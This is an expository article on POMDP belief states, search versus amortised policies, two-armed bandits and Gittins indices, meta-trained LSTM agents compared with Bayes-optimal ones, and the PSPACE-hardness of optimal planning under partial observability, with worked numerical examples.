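# Belief states, search and the limits of memory-based learned agents

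## Belief states, policies and look-ahead

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that must act without seeing the whole state of its world. Control engineers and operations researchers developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s. Engineers have since applied it to machine maintenance, driving in traffic, and robots that grasp objects or search for a target. The theory's central idea is the belief state, the probability that the agent should assign to each possible state of the world, given everything it has seen and done.

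An agent whose belief state is exactly right must still choose an action, and finding the best one can be most of the work. The best action depends on what could follow from it, including what the agent would learn and how it would use that knowledge. Some programs work through those futures when they have to decide. Others, today mostly neural networks, are trained at length beforehand and then produce an action in a single step that takes little computation. How close a trained network can come to the best possible decisions depends a good deal on how hard it is to get from belief to action.

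### The model and the belief update

Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, set out the model in its usual form. The model has sets of states $s$, actions $a$ and observations $o$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent does not see $s'$, but receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o\mid s',a)$. The definition also includes an initial belief $b_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

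After each step the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If the old belief is $b$, the new belief $b'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state before the observation arrives, based on the old probabilities and the world's dynamics. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation and serves only to make the new probabilities add up to one.

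Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a small example. A robot stands on one of four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises when it gets there; the other three look alike. When the robot tries to move east or west, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into the end wall leaves it where it was. At the start, each of the three ordinary squares has a probability of one third. The robot moves east and does not see the goal. Based on the move alone, the probabilities of the four squares would be 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. Not seeing the goal rules out the third square, and dividing the rest by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The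 robot has learned a fair amount about where it is, even though both observations fit three of the four squares.

### Why the belief is enough for one agent

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. For a single agent, there is always an optimal policy that depends on past actions and observations only through the current belief state, together with the number of steps remaining if the task has a fixed end. The policy therefore doesn't need the full history, which gets longer with every step. The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to predicting the future or choosing well. The idea goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Smallwood and Sondik worked out the case with a fixed end in *The Optimal Control of Partially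 Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), and Kaelbling and colleagues later brought this work to an artificial intelligence audience.

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief. For any action the agent takes next, the expected reward and the chance of each observation are the same after either history, because both are averages over the same probabilities. The next beliefs also match, since the update uses only the old belief, the action and the observation. A plan that is best after one history is therefore best after the other, so a solver can treat the belief itself as the state of a new problem in which nothing is hidden.

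The result depends on three conditions. First, the agent must keep the whole distribution, because an agent that remembered only the most probable state could not tell when it was lost and should stop to read a map. Second, the model must be correct. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the reward in the new problem looks strange, since the agent seems to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. This does no harm as long as the agent updates its beliefs correctly from a correct model, because they then stay in line with the true probabilities, but with a wrong model they may not. Third, the rest of the world must follow fixed probabilities, which is why one player's belief is not enough in a game like poker.

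Where the conditions hold, no further fact about the past can help. Planning beyond the belief state adds computation but no information. The belief and the model already determine the best action, but finding it still takes work, just as solving a sudoku takes work even though the printed numbers determine the empty squares.

### The Bellman equation

The calculation has a standard form. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onward under a stated policy. Write $V_t(b)$ for the value of belief $b$ under the best policy when $t$ decisions remain. Then

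$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big[\,r(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b')\Big].$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the immediate expected reward, the average of $r(s,a)$ over states weighted by the belief. $P(o\mid b,a)$ is the probability of seeing $o$ next, which is also the denominator in the belief update. The belief $b'$ is what the agent would believe after seeing $o$, so each observation has its own $b'$, and $V_{t-1}(b')$ is the value of acting optimally from there with one fewer decision left. The sum averages over observations because the agent cannot know in advance which one it will see, $\gamma$ discounts that average for the delay, and the maximum selects the best action. The recursion ends at the last decision, where only the immediate reward counts.

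The value of information needs no separate term, because $V_{t-1}(b')$ contains its own maximum, over a choice the agent makes after seeing $o$. An observation that would change this later choice therefore raises the value of the action that produces it. An agent that maximises $r(b,a)$ alone makes the myopic choice. This takes very little computation, but Lauri and colleagues note that there is no guarantee on how much worse it is than the optimum.

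The tiger problem, a standard teaching example that Kaelbling and colleagues analyse at length, shows the difference in numbers. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, at a loss of 1 point, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem restarts.

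From an even belief, hearing the tiger on the left once raises the probability of "left" to 0.85, and hearing it there again raises it to about 0.97. With a belief of 0.97 and one decision left, the agent should open the door on the right, which is worth about 6.7 on average, because listening is worth −1. With the same belief, two decisions left and no discounting, it should listen first. If it opens at once, it expects 6.7 and then faces a fresh tiger with an even belief and a single decision, where the best it can do is listen, for a total of 5.7. If it listens first, there is an 83% chance that it hears the tiger on the left again, which raises the belief to 0.995 and makes opening worth 9.4. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.85, opening is too risky, and the agent listens again. Listening first is therefore worth about 6.6 in total. The myopic agent opens in both cases because it ignores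 the time remaining, and it loses almost a full point when there are two decisions left.

### How the futures multiply

Two steps of the tiger problem can be worked out by hand, but the tree of futures grows very quickly. Every decision branches into all the available actions, and every action into all the observations that might follow. With 5 actions and 10 observations, there are 50 possible paths after one step and 2,500 after two. After six steps, which is not very far ahead for a robot crossing a building, there are $50^6$, or about 15.6 billion.

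Solving the problem in advance for every possible belief can be worse still. Smallwood and Sondik proved that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief, like a bowl made of flat facets. Each facet corresponds to a conditional plan, which specifies a first action and what to do after each possible observation. A fixed plan's value is an average over states weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief, and the optimal value at each belief is that of the best plan there. The exact solution therefore has a finite description, but that description can be enormous. If $n$ plans matter with one fewer step to go, a solver may have to consider as many as $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$ plans now, where $|A|$ and $|\Omega|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. With 5 actions and 10 observations, that means up to 5 plans for one step,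 about 49 million for two, and a 78-digit number for three.

Usually, most of those plans are not the best choice at any belief state, so a solver can discard them. In the tiger problem, only 5 of the 27 candidate two-step plans remain. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues found that their exact method, which avoids generating most of the useless plans, became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

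### Tracking, representing and deciding

An agent that "handles uncertainty well" may be good at any of three separate jobs. Tracking is computing the new belief after each observation. Representing is holding that belief in a form small enough to store and easy to use. Deciding is using the belief to choose an action.

Belief states can themselves be hard to track and represent. Thirty yes-or-no unknowns make about a billion possible states, and an exact update has to visit them all. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller describe computing or representing a full belief state as intractable for large problems, and work with approximate beliefs. Many planners keep a collection of sampled states instead of the full list of probabilities. Another common method is to store a single best estimate with a margin of error. This works for many engineering problems, but Kaelbling and colleagues observe that it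 does not work for a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of a building but cannot tell whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

The representation can sometimes be far smaller than the belief. When the tiger problem continues indefinitely, with discounting, and the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door, the optimal policy is to listen until one side has two more reports of the tiger than the other, then open the door with fewer reports. An agent following this policy needs to remember only the difference between the two counts. If the accuracy of listening drops from 85% to 65%, the required difference rises to five, so the agent needs more memory. For some problems, no fixed amount of memory is enough to follow the optimal policy.

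Chess is the opposite case, where tracking and representing are trivial. Both players see everything, so the belief puts probability one on a single position. The position must include more than the arrangement of pieces: whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether an en passant capture is available, how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and which positions have occurred before, since repetition can lead to a draw. With these included, the position is the belief state, and all the difficulty of chess lies in deciding. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a game with about 30 legal moves at each turn has some $10^{120}$ continuations from the opening position, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Hsu (2025), in the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950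 chess paper*, puts the gain from modern hardware at a factor of about $10^8$, which is far too small to make this search feasible.

### Search and amortised policies

The full calculation is infeasible for all but the smallest problems, so practical programs approximate it, and they differ in when they do most of the computation. Look-ahead is choosing an action by working out what could follow from it. Search is look-ahead carried out by an explicit procedure that examines many possible futures when a decision is due. An amortised policy is instead computed during training, so choosing an action takes only a small, fixed amount of computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many later periods. Shannon also considered the simplest version, a dictionary with an entry for every possible chess position. A neural network that maps a position straight to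 a move is a compressed and fallible version of that dictionary.

Computing a policy in advance and searching at each move both have drawbacks. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, observe that a policy computed in advance can take hours to prepare, and that a small change in the environment may require computing it again from scratch. Search handles such changes more easily and considers only beliefs the agent could reach from its current one, but it must be repeated at every move within the time available.

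Search programs therefore look at only a small part of the tree. One approach fixes a limited number of random scenarios in advance and follows only the observations that occur in them. With 100 scenarios, the 15.6 billion paths at depth six shrink to about 1.6 million. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the best-known Go programs, grows its tree by repeated simulation and runs most of its simulations in the branches that have looked promising so far. It eventually finds the optimal action if given unlimited simulations, but Lauri and colleagues warn that with a realistic number it can get stuck exploring a deep, unhelpful branch.

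Search and precomputation also work well together. A program can search a few steps ahead and then use stored estimates of the value at the leaves of the search tree. If the stored estimates are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, an exact search to depth $D$ gives a value that is wrong by at most $\gamma^D\epsilon$. Ross and colleagues use this theorem to argue for combining the two. The argument is good, but the guaranteed gain can be modest. With a discount factor of 0.95, six full steps of look-ahead require searching those 15.6 billion paths and reduce the worst-case error by only about a quarter. In practice the improvement is sometimes far larger. Another combination, which needs less computation, takes an existing policy, tries each possible first action, simulates the policy from there on, and picks the action that did best on average. With enough simulations, the result is very likely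 to be at least as good as the original policy. However, this method cannot repair a policy that needs several changes in a row before any benefit appears.

Computing in advance cannot always replace computing at decision time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that, for partially observed problems in general, there is most likely no efficient way to act optimally, even after unlimited precomputation. This is a worst-case result, and many problems are much easier. Ortega, Wang and colleagues argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that networks with memory, when trained on many related tasks, come to track the relevant sufficient statistics and act nearly optimally on them. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on small problems in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), and a NeurIPS reviewer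 objected that the mapping from such statistics to a decision need not be simple.

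## Two-armed bandits: trained agents that match the optimum

The claim that networks with memory learn to act almost optimally starts from how they are trained. In meta-training, as Ortega and colleagues describe it, a computer draws a task at random from some distribution, lets the network work on it for a fixed number of steps, adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, and draws another task. The network receives no label for the task. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network is then a memory-based agent, because it can store what it learns about a new task only in its internal state, which carries information from one step to the next.

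Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden facts about a task, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, and let $P(\theta)$ be the probability that training draws a task with those facts. A strategy $\pi$ incurs a loss $\ell(\pi;\tau)$ on a sequence of observations $\tau$. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbf{E}[\ell]=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\ell(\pi;\tau).$$

A Bayesian with the prior $P(\theta)$ would try to minimise this same quantity. The sums are usually far too large to compute, but training can estimate them by sampling. Each training episode is a random draw from $P(\theta)$ followed by a random draw from $P(\tau\mid\theta)$, so the average loss over many episodes estimates the double sum. A network that minimises this average must behave as the Bayesian would, at least on sequences that are likely in training, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

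Suppose, for example, that a network is trained to give the probability of heads on a coin's next toss, and that each training coin's chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the training sequences that begin with two heads, the third toss is heads in three quarters of cases, because that group contains more than its share of coins biased towards heads. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, and an answer of 3/4 minimises it after two heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since it puts the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $t$ tosses at $(h+1)/(t+2)$. The network arrives there by fitting frequencies, which is why Ortega and colleagues describe the method as turning a problem of inference into one of regression.

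The formula also shows that the memory has to hold $h$ and $t$. Ortega and colleagues describe the memory as a state machine, a set of states with a rule for moving between them after each observation. Heads then tails should lead to the same state as tails then heads, so the states for a coin form a triangular grid. They trained a small network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses, projected its memory onto two dimensions, and found a very similar grid. However, the training loss does not force a network to merge equivalent histories, and separate training runs can produce different state machines.

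### From predicting to acting

The simplest task that adds choices is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability and otherwise nothing, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can in a limited number of pulls. The biostatistician William Thompson posed the problem in 1933. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) repeats Peter Whittle's story that it so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". It remains a standard test of exploration, including for language models.

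A two-armed bandit is a POMDP whose hidden state, the pair of payoff probabilities, never changes. With a uniform prior for each arm, the belief state can be summarized by four counts, the successes and failures so far on each arm. The belief is therefore trivial to track and represent, but choosing an arm is harder because a pull can bring information as well as reward.

Suppose that two pulls remain. The agent knows that one arm pays 0.55 on average. It has never tried the other, whose probability of paying could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Taking the known arm twice earns 1.10. Trying the unknown arm first earns 0.5 on average, and the result then guides the second pull. After a success the unknown arm's expected payoff rises to 2/3, so the agent stays with it. After a failure it drops to 1/3, so the agent goes back to the known arm. The expected total is

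$$0.5+0.5\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+0.5\cdot 0.55\approx 1.108,$$

which is slightly better than 1.10. With one pull left and the same counts, the known arm is the better choice, at 0.55 against 0.5. A myopic agent would take the known arm both times.

If the known arm pays $\lambda$ instead of 0.55, the two plans are equally good when

$$2\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\lambda,$$

so the break-even payoff is $\lambda=5/9$, or about 0.556. With three pulls left, the same kind of calculation gives 13/22, or about 0.591, because a lucky discovery has longer to pay off.

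Ortega and colleagues describe how to train two kinds of agent for tasks like this, in addition to the predictor. One is a Thompson sampler, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. The training program generates each task, so it can supply the choice of an expert who knows which arm is better. The network learns to predict that choice, while its own actions determine what it sees. This is almost the same regression as in the coin task, with the expert's action as the target instead of the next toss.

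Thompson sampling is popular and works well over long runs, but it is not Bayes-optimal. In the example, it pulls the unknown arm with probability 0.45, the chance that this arm pays better than 0.55, whether one or two pulls remain. Over two pulls it averages about 1.074, less than an agent would earn by never experimenting.

The Bayes-optimal agent is harder to train because there is no expert to copy. An expert who knows the arms never needs to explore, so that expert's choices can't show when exploring is worthwhile. The right first pull depends on how well the agent will use the result, and early in training it uses results badly. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the network estimates the value of each action, and training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the network's own estimate for the next step. The agent chooses at random at first, then gradually favours the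 action with the highest estimate. Both the targets and the data therefore shift as the policy improves. An agent that settles too early on what looks best stops reaching the situations where it could learn the value of exploring. Designers generally use trial and error to decide how quickly to reduce the randomness.

### The Gittins index

The break-even payoff leads to an exact solution for a large class of bandits. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, considers an agent choosing between one uncertain arm and a safe arm that pays $\lambda$ at every pull. The Gittins index of the uncertain arm is the $\lambda$ at which the agent is indifferent between them. It is also the highest price per pull a rational player would pay to play the uncertain arm if free to stop at any time.

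Let $n$ be the number of observations of the arm and $\Sigma$ the number of successes, with a uniform prior counting as one success in two observations. The advantage of having the uncertain arm available is

$$V(\Sigma,n)=\max\Big\{\frac{\Sigma}{n}-\lambda+\gamma\,\mathbf{E}\big[V(\Sigma+Y,\,n+1)\big],\;0\Big\},$$

where $Y$ is the next payoff and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The zero stands for switching to the safe arm for good, since the safe arm teaches nothing and so gives the agent no reason to switch back. The index is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $V$ is zero. Edwards's software finds it by trying a value of $\lambda$, working out $V$ backwards from a distant horizon, and repeatedly halving the range in which the index must lie. It took just over four minutes to compute the index to within 0.0001 for 5,151 states of a pay-or-nothing arm.

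If play never ends, the discount factor is constant, and only the pulled arm changes state, then always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) traces this result to Gittins and Jones in 1974 and emphasises how much calculation it saves. Ten arms with 1,000 possible belief states each have $10^{30}$ combined states, but computing the indices takes at most 10,000 one-arm calculations.

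The guarantee generally fails when the last pull is fixed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) points out that it fails even for a version of the index that takes the remaining time into account. One exception is a choice between an unknown arm and a known one, as in the two-pull example. When both arms are unknown, time spent on one leaves less time to benefit from the other, so the agent can no longer evaluate each arm separately. The loss is often small. Lattimore's version performed well with two Gaussian arms, and the tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes several harder problems in which the index still gives strong policies.

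### Trained agents on twenty-step tasks

Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind chose 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, with observations drawn from coins, three-sided dice, and exponential and Gaussian distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with all-or-nothing rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The agents were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks that learn what to keep in their memory cells and what to discard. Each bandit agent had a memory of 512 numbers, although an all-or-nothing bandit requires only four. It learned from reward alone, over 100 million training steps.

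For prediction, the researchers compared the network's probabilities with the optimal ones at every step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For bandits, they compared average total reward instead, because several different policies can be optimal. They trained ten agents on each task and tested each agent on 500 episodes. On these measures, the trained agents were nearly indistinguishable from the optimal ones. Training runs with different random starting weights produced very similar behaviour, and in the examples shown, the agents still closely matched the optimal ones when episodes ran for 30 steps instead of 20.

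However, an agent could get many close decisions wrong and still earn almost the same total reward. In the two-pull example, the wrong first choice reduces the reward by 0.008 out of 1.108, less than one per cent. The bandit results are therefore good evidence that the agents earn near-optimal reward, but weaker evidence that they make the optimal choice at each pull.

The benchmark for the bandits was also slightly off. In their appendix, Mikulik and colleagues give the correct recursion for an episode of fixed length, with no value after the last pull, but they call the direct calculation intractable and use Gittins indices instead. They cite *Towards a Neural Statistician*, by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey, for the method of computing the indices. That paper is on a different subject, so they may well have meant James Edwards's paper on the index. If so, their indices were for endless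 play. With their discount factor of 0.95, 36% of the weight in endless play falls after the twentieth pull. At the last pull of an episode, an untried arm is worth exactly 0.5, but its endless-play index is still about 0.76 because it includes the value of information that the player will have no chance to use. An index adjusted for the episode's length would be better, but according to Lattimore it would still not be exactly optimal.

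The exact solution for the pay-or-nothing bandits was easy to compute. After $t$ pulls the four counts add up to $t$, which can happen in $\binom{t+3}{3}$ ways. Summing over every decision from $t=0$ to $t=19$ gives $\binom{23}{4}=8{,}855$ decision states. Each state has two arms with two possible outcomes each, so working backwards from the last pull means evaluating about 35,000 branches, which a computer does almost instantly. Jacko shows that exact solutions are feasible for much larger bandits than researchers commonly assume.

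This probably makes little difference to the conclusion, because an index player should earn almost as much as an exactly optimal one. But it means the bandit agents matched a very good approximation to the optimum rather than the optimum itself. Since the measure was an absolute difference in reward, an agent that earned more than the index player would also have counted as dissimilar to it.

### What the memory contains

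Two agents can earn the same reward while keeping track of different things, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They used the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a fixed way to translate each state of $N$ into a state of $M$ so that, when both receive the same inputs, their states continue to match under the translation and their outputs are always the same. The researchers trained a small neural network to translate the states. They then measured how far the translated states were from $M$'s actual states, and how much the output changed when $M$ took over from a translated state.

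The optimal agent simulated the trained network well. The translator could recover the right counts from the network's memory, and the optimal agent could continue from them with almost no change in output. When the network simulated the optimal agent, the outputs did not always match, probably because the network had not merged all equivalent histories. After heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, the optimal predictor is in the same state, but the network may be in two different ones, and no translation can turn one state into two. The network's memory would then be a sufficient statistic that also keeps some irrelevant detail about order.

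The direction that succeeded is also the easier test to pass. On the bandits, even untrained networks with random weights had a low state error, because a large random network tends to end up in a different state after every history. A flexible translator can recover the counts from such a state even though the network has learned nothing, so one reviewer wondered how much of the structural result came from the translator. The low output error is better evidence because it also depends on what the agents do.

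Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the comparison on a 40-pull bandit. They compared the two agents on pulls chosen by the optimal agent, whereas Mikulik and colleagues had used pulls chosen by the trained network. Again, the trained network earned nearly optimal reward, but its recurrent memory did not reduce to the counts. When they trained part of the network to predict the next observation and reward, a compact layer in the network came closer to the true belief state.

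Another reviewer had guessed that the surplus detail might hurt performance when the task changes. Kuo and colleagues tested something close to this on a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger sometimes moves. They trained agents on a task where listening was right 70% of the time, then tested them with listening that was right 80% of the time. Agents with the extra prediction training averaged about −16, and those without it about −26. But the agents without it had already fallen short of the optimum on the version they trained on, and they had also failed a bandit that demanded more deliberate exploration. Their lower score may therefore have little to do with how compactly they stored the past.

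### The objection from chess and Go

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues, the first reviewer found the central result unsurprising, reasoning that training can find the optimal policy if the network can represent it and the feedback is highest for it. The reviewer's more important objection was that in larger problems, working out what to do may still be hard even when an agent holds all the right statistics. The reviewer gave chess and Go as examples, where this difficulty "is why programs use lookahead", and said the trained agents "cannot do that as formulated".

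At each pull, these agents make one forward pass, a single run from input to output with a fixed amount of computation, and do no separate search before acting. A forward pass might still include some planning, and researchers have since found recurrent networks that plan in the puzzle game Sokoban. In a 20-pull bandit, the agent doesn't need to plan as it plays, because training has already shaped its choices to account for later pulls.

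Training took 100 million trials, an amount the reviewer called "eye-watering", for a bandit whose optimal value function is "very smooth and simple". Smoothness lets a network fill in the gaps between the situations it has seen. One more success changes an arm's estimated payoff only a little, and by less as the counts grow, so similar counts have similar values. Chess is less smooth, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

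The count of 8,855 decision states supports the reviewer's point more strongly than the review's own argument did. If each training step is one pull, the agents had on average more than 11,000 pulls for every decision state. A table with one entry per state could hold the whole optimal policy without generalising. Ortega and colleagues' theory explains that the number is so small because the order of past results does not matter, so the roughly 367 billion possible histories at which a 20-pull agent might have to decide collapse into 8,855 groups. They note that in tasks without such regularity, the number of cases the network must treat differently can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

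A second reviewer asked why anyone would expect networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems, and wanted experiments that could have counted against the hypothesis. The published paper is slightly more cautious than the submission. The submitted abstract said the method "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, even on tasks that nobody can yet model tractably, and the final version replaces "is" with "might serve as". The authors kept a sentence about how well their methodology scales up, to which the first reviewer had also objected. That reviewer had judged the experiments solid but thought the authors extrapolated too far from them. After reading their reply, the reviewer raised the score and suggested a plenary talk because of the paper's value for teaching.

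### Two conditions for the optimum

Mikulik and colleagues note that their result requires that some setting of the network's weights produce the optimal policy and that training reach that setting. They add that one or both conditions may fail in more complex cases, and that the kind of suboptimal behaviour this would produce needs further study. If both conditions hold, the result follows almost by definition, because the training objective is the expected reward under the prior. The experiments provide evidence that the conditions hold, or very nearly hold, for 14 small tasks.

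In an appendix, the researchers also tested what happens when the first condition fails, by replacing the LSTM with networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows made performance much worse. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode almost restored it, while on others the improvement leveled off earlier. A network that forgets nothing might also fail the condition, because the hardness theorem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis suggests that for some partially observed problems no network of practical size could represent the optimal policy.

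Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested the same two conditions on a much harder inference problem. Their networks predicted sequences of 256 zeros and ones from a coin whose bias jumped at hidden moments. There are $2^{255}$ ways to cut such a sequence into segments, and an ideal predictor has to weigh a very large number of them. Efficient exact algorithms for doing this were already known for two patterns of jumps, so the researchers could compare the networks with the optimum. The best training runs came very close to it with several kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, the type behind today's language models. Results varied with the networks' random starting weights, and accuracy declined on sequences much longer than those in training.

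This extends the evidence for learned inference well beyond counting successes and failures. But the test involved only prediction, which requires the right probabilities but not choosing an action.

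## Easy beliefs with hard decisions: a logic problem and Wordle

An agent can work out the exact probabilities with almost no computation and still face a choice that no known method can make efficiently. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis built such a problem in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* by turning a logical formula into a game against coin tosses.

### A game with a hidden clause

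The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins a few variables or their negations with "or", so it is satisfied if at least one of them is true. The game first picks one clause at random and hides the choice from the agent. The agent and a fair coin then take turns setting the variables to true or false in a fixed order, starting with the agent. Once every variable is set, the agent receives a penalty of 1 if the hidden clause is unsatisfied and 0 otherwise.

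The agent sees the result of every toss, but the tosses carry no information about which clause is hidden, so each of the $m$ clauses keeps a probability of $1/m$ throughout. The agent can also check which clauses the settings so far have satisfied. Its belief state is therefore a list of equally likely clauses, each marked as satisfied or not, and updating it takes one pass through the list. A network could store this list in $m$ bits, plus a count of the variables already set.

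The expected cost is the average share of clauses that end up unsatisfied:

$$\mathbf{E}[\text{cost}]=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pr(\text{clause } i\text{ ends unsatisfied}).$$

Take three variables and three clauses:

$$(x\lor y\lor z),\qquad (x\lor\lnot y\lor\lnot z),\qquad (\lnot x\lor y).$$

The agent sets $x$, a coin sets $y$, and the agent sets $z$. Making $x$ true satisfies the first two clauses, while making it false satisfies only the third. An agent that chooses the value satisfying more clauses therefore makes $x$ true. The clause $(\lnot x\lor y)$ then fails if the coin makes $y$ false, which happens half the time. This clause is the hidden one with probability 1/3, so the expected cost is 1/6.

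If the agent makes $x$ false instead, the clauses left to satisfy are $y\lor z$ and $\lnot y\lor\lnot z$. The agent sees $y$ before it has to set $z$, so it can satisfy both clauses, whatever the value of $y$, by giving $z$ the opposite value.

Making $x$ false is the better move only because the agent can set $z$ two steps later, after seeing the result of a coin toss. If it had to set $z$ before the toss, making $x$ false would also lose 1/6. The difficulty is entirely in looking ahead. The agent has no reason to explore, as it would in a bandit problem, because no action reveals anything about the hidden clause.

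### Why the best action is hard to find

Three variables have eight possible settings, but sixty have about $10^{18}$, and no known method always avoids examining a very large share of them.

The agent can play at no cost exactly when it can satisfy all the clauses however the tosses fall. In the example, this means there is a value of $x$ such that for every value of $y$ there is a value of $z$ that makes the formula true. Deciding whether a statement that alternates "there is" and "for every" in this way is true is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, however long the computation takes. This problem is in PSPACE because a program can search the tree of settings while remembering only the branch it is on, although the search can take exponentially long.

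Every problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into a formula of this kind, so an efficient way to find the best action in every clause game would also solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently, including all those in the better-known class NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that optimal planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, and so even less likely to have an efficient solution than the NP-complete problems.

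They also considered agents that receive no observations, and found that planning for them is NP-complete, and so probably easier than planning for agents that can see. A blind agent's plan is just a list of actions. An agent that can see does at least as well, but its plan needs a response to each thing it might see, and twenty coin tosses have about a million possible sequences of results.

### What unlimited preparation can buy

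An amortised policy moves the computation into training, but Corollary 1 of the 1987 paper limits how much this can reduce the difficulty at decision time. Unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, no polynomial-time algorithm can always act optimally on every partially observed problem, even when it is given the observations so far and a string of polynomial length prepared for that problem. This holds however long the preparation takes and whatever method it uses.

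The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. A problem in NP has the form "is there a solution that passes this quick check?" At the second level, the question becomes "is there a choice such that, for every reply, the result passes this quick check?" A quantified formula can have as many alternations as it has variables, and complexity theorists generally believe that two are not enough to express every such formula.

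To prove this, suppose the strings existed. A formula would then be true exactly when some string let the algorithm satisfy all the clauses on every run of coin tosses. Testing one string against one run is quick because it takes only a single game. A question with any number of alternations would therefore reduce to one with two, and since every problem in PSPACE translates into such a formula, all of PSPACE would lie in the second level.

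The weights of a trained network are a string of this kind. Training is the preparation, and the forward passes made during play are the polynomial-time algorithm. The corollary implies that, for some formulas, no network of reasonable size has weights that encode optimal play. This holds even if each formula gets its own network, trained on that formula alone for any length of time, so the obstacle is not a failure to generalise.

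However, this is not a reason to prefer search to trained networks. A program that searches for polynomial time before each move is also a polynomial-time algorithm, so the corollary applies to it too, whether or not a network guides the search. The only searches it doesn't cover are those that may take exponential time.

### How far the theorem reaches

The corollary describes what happens as problems grow, and implies little about a problem of a given size. Suppose that a formula has 40 variables and the agent sets every second one. A table of the agent's best replies needs one bit for each run of tosses that can precede a decision, or about a million bits, which is tiny compared with current networks. With 100 variables the table needs about $10^{15}$ bits, or 140 terabytes, and with 200 it is too large to store. Even then, a particular formula may have a simple optimal rule, such as always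 giving $z$ the opposite value to $y$. The theorem guarantees only that some formulas have no such rule.

Another objection is that an agent doesn't need to play perfectly. If a formula is false, some run of tosses defeats the agent, but there may be only one. With 20 tosses and 50 clauses, the lowest possible expected cost could then be about 0.00000002, and an agent that wrongly treated this as zero would lose almost nothing. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) make this point in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* about the 1987 result, whose proof that planning is hard applies only when the permitted error is exponentially small.

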